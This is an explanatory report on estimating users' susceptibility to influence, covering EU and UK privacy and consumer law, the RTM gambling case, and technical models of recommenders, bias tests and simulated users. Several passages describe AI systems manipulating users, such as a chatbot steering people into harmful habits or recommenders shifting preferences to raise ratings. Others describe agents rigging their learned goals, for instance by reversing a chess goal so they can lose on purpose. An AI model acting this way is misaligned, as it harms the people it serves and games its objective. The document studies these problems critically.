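Chatbot companies already profile users to protect them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (September 2025) that ChatGPT would estimate people's ages from how they used it and treat them as under 18 when in doubt. In some cases the company might ask for identification, which Altman called a worthwhile compromise of adults' privacy. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

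The harm from a detector's errors depends on what the company does with the results. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of the 0.15 percent of users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. (Both of the detector's rates are invented.) Among 800 million users, it would correctly flag about 1.1 million people and wrongly flag about 8 million, so only 12 percent of its alarms would be right. Showing 8 million people a helpline number they don't need is probably acceptable, but having employees read their private conversations or telephone their families would be much harder to justify.

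Age is an easier case, because children are a far larger share of the population than unusually susceptible people are, and an adult mistaken for a child can correct the error with a document, which someone wrongly labelled as lonely cannot do.

*The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, objects to rules that would make this kind of profiling more common. It argues that because vulnerability changes over time, a company that has to avoid exploiting vulnerable people would have a reason to keep collecting and inferring data about their health, money and psychology. The Centre is a think tank whose corporate members would have to comply with such rules, but its argument holds for susceptibility that comes and goes, because only continual monitoring could track it.

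### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their preferences or behaviour. Scoring a person's susceptibility easily fits that definition. A company may profile people if it has a legal basis, such as their consent, but it must stop profiling them for direct marketing if they object.

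A company must also process data fairly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, European data protection authorities consider that "dark patterns" breach this duty. These are designs that manipulate people into choices that harm their privacy. The GDPR separately restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. The Forum suggests that profiling people for political messages could significantly affect them even when it does no serious harm.

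Stricter rules cover special categories of data, which include health, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company may not process these unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. As the Centre for Information Policy Leadership explains, the EU's Court of Justice has extended the rules to data from which someone could infer such a characteristic with sufficient likelihood. An inferred gambling addiction would therefore probably count as health data. A measure of how far someone's taste in music moves after a recommendation probably would not, and neither loneliness nor lack of money is a special category.

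These restrictions apply even when the company means well. A company that infers a person's addiction to stop sending them casino advertisements is still processing health data.

The EU is revising the GDPR as part of a wider simplification of its digital rules. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Under that definition, a score attached to an account number is personal data for a company that can connect the number to a person.

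### A gambler's consent

Consent may not protect people who are easily led, since a company can lead them to consent. The English case *RTM v Bonne Terre* tested whether the law takes this into account. RTM, a problem gambler, used Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. The company placed cookies on his devices, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing. Mishcon de Reya's *RTM v Bonne Terre* quotes his complaint that this was marketing "which he could not handle and which fed his compulsive behaviour".

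RTM won in the High Court in January 2025, in a ruling summarised in Brick Court Chambers' *High Court rules against Sky Betting & Gaming in data protection claim* (2025). He had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but the judge found that his gambling condition had impaired his autonomy so much that he had not consented freely enough. This made all of the company's activities unlawful.

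The Court of Appeal reversed this on 21 April 2026. According to the court's summary of the judgment, *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the person did something that clearly signified agreement, and that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what was in the person's mind, and the person's vulnerability is irrelevant.

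The company and the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection in the UK, had argued that it could matter whether a company knew its customer was a problem gambler. The court rejected that too. It held that the High Court was wrong to treat the profiling as necessarily unlawful, and sent the case back for further decisions. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026) notes that some of the court's side remarks may have made a different argument possible.

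In effect, a click to consent is now treated the same whoever makes it, so the rules on consent give susceptible people no extra protection. But the High Court's approach had its own privacy problem. A company can't tell whose consent is impaired without estimating its customers' states of mind, so the ruling would have given every gambling site a reason to work out which of its customers were addicts.

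### Whether the AI Act covers suggestibility

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This and the Act's other bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

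The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban as covering only people whose susceptibility results from belonging to one of the listed groups. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may qualify as a specific economic situation, but loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. The ban also does not cover targeting by broad characteristics such as the make of someone's phone. It would not cover the system in the feedback experiments that learned to target people who liked red, unless those people also belonged to a listed group.

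A related ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques protects everyone, and the Commission thinks it may cover the exploitation of loneliness. This ban doesn't require intent. The guidelines describe a well-being chatbot that exploits individual weaknesses and steers certain users into dangerous habits, such as excessive exercise without rest. The chatbot is illegal if serious harm is reasonably likely and the provider has not taken suitable precautions. Williams and colleagues produced similar behaviour in simulation, so a developer could break the law simply by training on user ratings and failing to check the result.

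The guidelines also avoid some of the problems of averages. Their "average consumer", a term from consumer law, is a legal standard of reasonableness, and an authority does not have to prove that a practice influenced any particular percentage of people. It can also examine the effect on specific individuals. In principle, a system that seriously harmed a few people could be illegal even if the typical user never noticed anything. But the Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold for both bans as high, and a case would be hard to prove because an authority would need evidence linking the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

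### The Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law comes closer to covering suggestibility. Its existing rules on unfair commercial practices recognise "credulity" as a kind of vulnerability. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace those rules. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new test of vulnerability keeps credulity and adds any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. That could include grief, and possibly loneliness.

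The proposed rules on profiling are narrower. They would ban advertising based on profiling if the company uses special categories of data, or knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. They would also ban personalised prices likely to harm a consumer if the company knows, with the same certainty, that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising doesn't. An advertiser who used a susceptibility score to target adults might therefore comply with that article, if the score didn't use or reveal anything in the special categories. The advertiser could still break the proposal's broader bans on manipulative design and unfair practices.

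Neither article would oblige companies to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable, which answers much of the objection the think tank raised six months before the proposal. But the articles also give companies a reason to avoid estimating susceptibility at all, since a company that doesn't will rarely know with reasonable certainty that a customer is vulnerable. If it builds a score to protect people, it gains that knowledge and becomes liable for how it treats them.

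The European Parliament and the national governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal. As drafted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for some large cross-border infringements.

### Giving everyone the same protection

A company can largely avoid the privacy problem by giving everyone the protection that the most susceptible people need. If its chatbot never encourages anyone to take heroin, the company doesn't have to identify which users are addicts. Developers can test for this with invented users, as in the hidden-goal audit, without scoring any real person's susceptibility.

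Several groups want the law to work this way. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls for an outright ban on manipulative and addictive design. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, asks lawmakers to redefine the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership disagrees with them about much else, but it also prefers banning unfair practices to classifying people.

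Any loss from protecting everybody falls on the people who didn't need the protection. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, protecting everybody is worthwhile when each susceptible user gains more than 49 times what each of the others loses. Stopping a chatbot from lying or encouraging drug use easily meets this condition, because ordinary users lose nothing. The condition is harder to meet for things that most people enjoy and a few can't control, such as betting offers or videos that play one after another.

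The Commission faced this choice with autoplay, endless scrolling and similar features. It considered making companies turn these off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch instead. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves people to defend themselves against features that companies design and test to keep them online. In the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in.

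Making autoplay opt-in would inconvenience ordinary users very little, since anyone who likes it could switch it on once. Companies would also not have to guess who can't cope with it. But some of the people who find autoplay hardest to resist would presumably switch it on too, and a company that wanted them to could keep asking.

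## Can a per-user model be learned without influencing the user?

A system normally has to observe a user's preferences changing to learn how easily they change. If a designer wants a per-user model to protect susceptible people, the exposures that identify those people may therefore cause the harm the model was meant to prevent. The amount of harm depends on how noisy the evidence is and whether the system can get it another way.

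### Two users who start in the same place

Dean and Morgenstern's model illustrates the problem. It represents a person's tastes and each item as arrows of length one. The person's affinity for an item, $a$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two arrows line up. Each exposure to an item multiplies the part of the person's arrow along the item's arrow by $1+\eta$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The model then rescales the person's arrow to length one.

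By Pythagoras, the squared length of the part along the item is $a^2$, and the squared length of the rest is $1-a^2$. The rest divided by the part along the item is $1/a^2 - 1$, and each exposure shrinks this ratio by a factor of $(1+\eta)^2$:

$$\frac{1}{a_{t+1}^2} - 1 = \frac{1}{(1+\eta)^2}\left(\frac{1}{a_t^2} - 1\right).$$

Suppose two users start with an affinity of 0.50 for cookery videos, so the ratio is 3 for both. One is susceptible, with $\eta = 0.1$, and the other is ordinary, with $\eta = 0.01$. After one exposure, the susceptible user's ratio is $3/1.21 = 2.48$, which gives an affinity of 0.536. The ordinary user's affinity is 0.504.

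If ratings were exact, one exposure would be enough to tell them apart, because dividing 3 by 2.48 gives 1.21, which determines $\eta$. Real ratings are noisy, so the table assumes one rating after each exposure, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. It again assumes that 2 percent of users are susceptible. The last column gives the probability of susceptibility that the system would typically assign to the susceptible user.

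| Exposures | Susceptible user's affinity | Ordinary user's affinity | Probability assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 27% |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.54 | over 99% |

By the time the system can identify the susceptible user with fair confidence, it has moved her halfway from 0.50 to complete agreement. Even this assumes generously that the system is given both users' starting points, the two possible values of $\eta$ and the rule their tastes follow. Better measurement helps. With half the noise, four exposures would typically raise the probability to 92 percent, at an affinity of 0.65.

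In this model, an item with an affinity of exactly zero leaves a user's tastes unchanged whatever their $\eta$, so a system can't learn $\eta$ by showing them an item that has no effect on them.

A recommender designed only to get high ratings does not need to learn $\eta$. Dean and Morgenstern show that it can keep recommending almost any item the person likes slightly until the person likes it more.

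### Holding preferences still

Dean and Morgenstern also ask whether a recommender could learn someone's initial preferences and then keep them nearly constant. They prove that the recommender can learn the initial preferences if the ratings contain no noise and the items shown cover every dimension of taste. In that case, the ratings distinguish the true initial preferences from any others close to them. They leave noisy ratings to future work.

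Always showing the item closest to the person's tastes would not keep them constant, because they would converge on that item. Instead, the recommender picks at random from a mixture of items, with odds that make their pulls balance around the original tastes. The proof requires three things:

- The recommender knows the initial preferences.
- The catalogue is rich enough to surround those preferences with items.
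- The person's sensitivity falls with each exposure, and is small enough from the start.

If sensitivity stays constant, preferences never settle, though they stay close to the target when $\eta$ is small. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone who remains easy to influence.

Both results also assume $\eta$ is known. Working back from later ratings to initial preferences requires knowing how far each exposure moved the person. Suppose the recommender uses the ordinary value of 0.01 for everyone and works back from the susceptible user's affinity of 0.83 after ten exposures. It will estimate that she started at 0.80 instead of 0.50. If it then uses that estimate to protect her original tastes, it will keep her near an affinity that its own recommendations produced.

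### Choices with two explanations

Many systems observe only what people choose. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out what an observer can learn from choices alone. A simulated user repeatedly picks from several options with unknown success rates and comes to favour those that seem to work best. A biased user misperceives some of the results. The observer sees the user's choices, but not the results or how the user perceived them.

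Suppose the bias is fixed, and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 20 percent of the time will seem to work 60 percent of the time, because 40 of the 80 failures in every hundred tries look like successes. The user will then choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the option worked 60 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer cannot tell these two cases apart, however many choices it sees. In their simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices did no better than guessing.

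Susceptibility differs from perceptual bias but creates a similar ambiguity. If someone watches more and more cookery videos, she may be easily influenced, or the videos may be very good. The proof depends on the observer not seeing the results, and a simulated observer who could see them did learn which users were biased. A platform with an independent measure of quality, such as other people's ratings of the same videos, would therefore be better able to distinguish the two explanations than the observer in the proof.

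Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias, in which a user overlooks more of an option's failures the more she believes in it. Nobody has yet established whether an observer can detect this bias by watching alone, but deliberate interventions can reveal it. If the observer makes the user's favoured option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it.

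In one version, the observer also forces the user to keep picking the option. In a gentler version, the observer causes a failure only when the user picks the option freely. After 16 rounds of the forced version, or 27 of the gentler one, a test could tell the two kinds of user apart at least 95 percent of the time if half of all users were biased.

Much of the burden of testing falls on unbiased users. In the gentler version, each unbiased user had an average of 9.6 forced failures, compared with 16.1 in the forced version. If only 2 percent of users were biased, testing everybody with the gentler version would impose about 470 failures on unbiased users for each biased user in the population. If the test also misclassified about 5 percent of each group, only 28 percent of the people it flagged would be biased.

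Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use. They want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes, and would limit tests on people to low-stakes settings with consent and real counter-evidence. The test also has to suit the bias. If someone has a fixed tendency to overlook successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, forced failures provide no information about that bias.

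### Old logs and similar people

Studying a company's existing records adds no new influence, but the company was already influencing the people in those records as it collected them. Lankireddy and colleagues analyse recommenders that treat users' preferences as fixed even though the recommendations change those preferences. Under some conditions, such a recommender still ends up with a correct estimate of what its users like, though it has helped to create those preferences. A recommender that mostly repeats what has already worked can also polarise its users, so how much a company experimented with its recommendations in the past affects the preferences recorded in its logs.

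Past influence can hide susceptibility. After 20 exposures, the susceptible user in the example has an affinity of 0.97, and one more exposure adds only 0.005, compared with 0.004 for the ordinary user. If the log begins at that point, the two users look almost equally hard to influence, and the susceptible user looks like someone who has always loved cookery.

If an accidental outage stops all recommendations for a day, researchers can compare what people do with and without them, and no one has to plan any extra influence. Researchers can also use the recommendations that companies such as Spotify already withhold at random. But an outage gives only one comparison per person, and within-person trials need hundreds, so outages are more useful for learning about groups than about individuals.

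The two-model method can score someone who was never in an experiment, but it requires influencing other people with similar records instead. It works only if similar people respond alike.

Survey research gives some idea of how much similar people's answers reveal about a person. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used data from about 2,000 people who answered more than 500 questions, some of them twice. For each question, they measured how far each person's answer was from the average. About 61 percent of the variation in these differences was stable over time, so a perfect predictor could explain that much. A statistical model that used a person's other answers and everyone else's answers to the question explained 15 percent, about a quarter of what was possible.

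Susceptibility may be harder to predict than these opinions and choices, since even questionnaires designed to measure it are weak predictors. A person's earlier answer to the same question was much more informative than anything else in the data, which is a reason to ask people directly.

### Asking people

A company could ask people what they think before and after an exposure. This reduces the noise, so the company needs fewer exposures, but it still needs at least one. The questions themselves can also influence people.

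Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein found in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (1993) that asking people once whether they intended to buy a product such as a car made them more likely to buy one. Asking repeatedly made people who had little intention of buying less likely to do so. The same question can therefore push people in different directions, so correcting everyone's answers by the average effect would not fix the error for each person.

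In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they agreed with a claim after every message from a persuasive chatbot. They warn that repeated questions may change people's behaviour and encourage them to keep their answers steady. A susceptible person who wants to seem consistent could look stubborn as a result.

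Asking people how much a message changed their minds is also unreliable, because they may answer a different question, such as how much they agree with the message. Moore and colleagues note that asking people what they would have thought without the message reduces this bias.

People may not even have a settled preference to report. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) cites a long line of psychological research finding that people often construct a preference while answering instead of retrieving one they already had. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so neither answer is obviously their true preference.

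Researchers sometimes deliberately word questions to influence the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared two paths that an agent could take through a task. The researchers wanted the answers to fit one of two mathematical models of preference, so they proposed several wordings and voted on which would best steer people towards each model. They chose "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for one model and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the other.

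A company can measure the average effect of its questions, though not the effect on each user, by asking a random half of users both before and after an exposure and the other half only afterwards.

### Trials that undo themselves

Another approach is to accept some influence and then reverse it, which can work perfectly in Dean and Morgenstern's model. Suppose someone's tastes involve only two unrelated subjects, with an affinity of 0.50 for cookery and 0.87 for travel. Showing her a travel video stretches the travel part of her tastes by $1+\eta$. Showing her a cookery video then stretches the cookery part by the same factor, which restores the original proportions whatever her $\eta$ is.

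The system can still learn whether she is susceptible from her rating of the cookery video in each pair, because the travel video first lowers her affinity for cookery to 0.465 if she is susceptible and to 0.496 if she is ordinary. With the same noise as before, the system would need about 145 pairs, or 290 exposures, to reach the same certainty about the susceptible user as it did after seven cookery videos, but her affinity for cookery would never fall more than 0.04 below its starting value.

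The trial reverses its own effects only if Dean and Morgenstern's rule is right. Under the mere-exposure rule that Curmei and colleagues describe, each video pulls her tastes towards it and erases part of her earlier tastes. With $\gamma = 0.1$, ten pairs would replace 88 percent of her original tastes with a roughly even liking for both subjects. Before the trial, the designer would have to know which rule applies, and finding that out also requires exposing people to something.

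Some effects fade on their own. Curmei and colleagues review experiments on hedonic adaptation in which people's enjoyment of a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points out of 100 in three days, and their enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points within a minute. If a trial measures the response immediately, researchers could therefore mistake a passing reaction for a lasting change. Moore and colleagues' data also show signs of fading. They sorted 84 people into two groups by how their beliefs moved during a conversation. The beliefs of 44 people barely moved, while those of the other 40 moved a lot early on and then drifted partly back.

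That split is not evidence that half of all people are susceptible. The method would have produced two groups even if susceptibility varied smoothly from person to person. Each person also had only one conversation, so the difference between the groups could come from the topic.

Getting consent makes a trial more ethical but may change its result. Someone who knows that a chatbot is about to test how easily it can influence her may be more careful than usual. Choosing a harmless topic has a similar drawback, since a person who is easy to influence about cookery may be hard to influence about vaccines. Ahn and colleagues found that most of the stable variation in people's answers was specific to the question. This question-specific variation was about 8.5 times as large as the variation from a general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. If susceptibility is equally specific, a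 safe trial may be a poor guide to how easily someone is influenced on topics where influence could do harm.

### Simulated users

A language model playing the user could go through any number of trials without harming anyone. Researchers call a model that imitates a particular person a digital twin. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared digital twins with the people they imitated.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the model's predictions and people's actual answers was only about 0.20. The predictions were on average 74.8 percent accurate, compared with 73.4 percent when the model had no information about the person and 74.6 percent when it had only demographic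 facts.

A correlation of 0.20 is too weak to identify a rare group. If real and predicted susceptibility both followed bell curves with that correlation, between 5 and 6 percent of the people with the highest 2 percent of predictions would be among the most susceptible 2 percent, compared with 2 percent of people picked at random.

The twins also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were better at imitating people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, and they often reasoned more carefully than the people they imitated. That makes them an especially poor guide to people who reason badly under pressure.

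Other work has found the same loss of variety. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), language models' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's, and the paper recommends using human participants to study extremes. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared the variation within each user's behaviour to the variation between users. Variation within a user was about 29 percent of the variation between users for real people and 70 to 87 percent for simulated users, which made the simulated users hard to tell apart.

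A simulation's answers can become more varied while it gets worse at imitating individuals. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of the twins' model with extra training on people's earlier answers. The training raised the spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but the predictions captured less of what was distinctive about each person's answers. A simulation could therefore contain the right number of susceptible people and still be wrong about who they are.

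Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of simulated belief change, reported in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They surveyed 391 people in the UK on three subjects, including a universal basic income, before and after those people read three Reddit comments. Six language models then imitated each person. When the models were given each person's initial view, five showed no clear overall bias in predicting the final views. But with all six, the simulated views changed more often and by smaller amounts than people's actual views, and most models underestimated how many people would end up at the extremes.

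Most people in the study kept their views and a few changed them a lot, but the models spread small changes over nearly everyone, which would hide a susceptible minority. Which comments convinced the simulated people also had almost no relation to which ones convinced the real people. Removing demographic and personality information made no consistent difference, but without people's real initial views, none of the models gave realistic results. In a simulation with many rounds, each round inherits the previous round's errors, so they may grow.

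Simulated users can also be far too easy to persuade. Moore and colleagues tested language models against a "persuader" that only repeated that a claim was true or false. In one case, this repetition moved a simulated user's belief from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while real arguments from GPT-5 barely moved it. The repeating persuader ranked second of six by how far each moved a standard simulated user.

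Moore and colleagues got better results from a simulated user with an explicit network of related beliefs, which it updated after each argument. With this design, repetition ranked last. A language model judge rated the simulated user's behaviour about as human-like as real people's. Predicting how specific people's beliefs would change was harder, and the new design was only slightly more accurate at this than the others.

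Simulated users are therefore more useful for testing systems, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments, than for estimating anything about real people.

### Learning without a reason to steer

Even if some influence is unavoidable, a designer can try to ensure that the system gains nothing by steering what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two standards for a system that learns what to aim for while it acts. Learning is "unriggable" if nothing the system does can change the expected result. It is "uninfluenceable" if the result depends only on facts about the world that the system can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not always true.

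The main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which parent the child asks for advice. Rewards are easier to earn as a banker.

| What the parents would say | What asking does | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Both would give the same answer, which the child doesn't know | Reveals the answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | May settle the career, but the child can't tell which way | Unriggable but influenceable |
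| The mother will say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows it | Lets the child pick the career | Riggable |

A recommender that learns a user's current preferences, and earns reward by satisfying them, can choose what it will learn by changing those preferences.

An unriggable learning process can still allow this kind of manipulation. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal so that it is rewarded for losing. Reversing the goal doesn't change the expected result of learning, since a win for white and a win for black are still each the goal half of the time. But the agent will reverse it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

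A learning process can be uninfluenceable only if there is a fixed fact for it to learn. A system could try to learn what someone's preferences were on a particular date, or, in a counterfactual method that Armstrong and colleagues propose, what it would have learned under a default policy. The counterfactual method resembles the natural shift. But if people construct some preferences only when someone asks, there may be no earlier fact to learn. The choice of question then partly determines the answer, as the choice of which parent to ask does when the parents' answers are independent.

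Susceptibility can fit the definition of uninfluenceable learning better than preferences do. In the two-user example, $\eta$ is a fixed number that the system can't change, so learning it is uninfluenceable. But the system still moved the susceptible user from 0.50 to 0.75 to learn it. Uninfluenceable learning removes the reason to steer the result, but not the side effects of learning. The system may even have a reason to cause them, because if it will earn more once it knows $\eta$, it can gain from more exposures. A system that only reads old logs has no influence while it learns, but another system that uses its estimates to raise engagement may have a strong reason to influence people.

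A designer could cap the total shift that the system may cause in any user during a test. But the size of each shift depends on $\eta$, which the test is supposed to measure. If the designer calculates the shift with the ordinary user's $\eta$, seven exposures count as 0.03, when they have actually moved the susceptible user by 0.25. If the designer uses the susceptible user's $\eta$ instead, a cap of 0.05 would allow only one cookery video, which would typically raise the system's estimate of the probability that she is susceptible from 2.0 percent to 2.1 percent.
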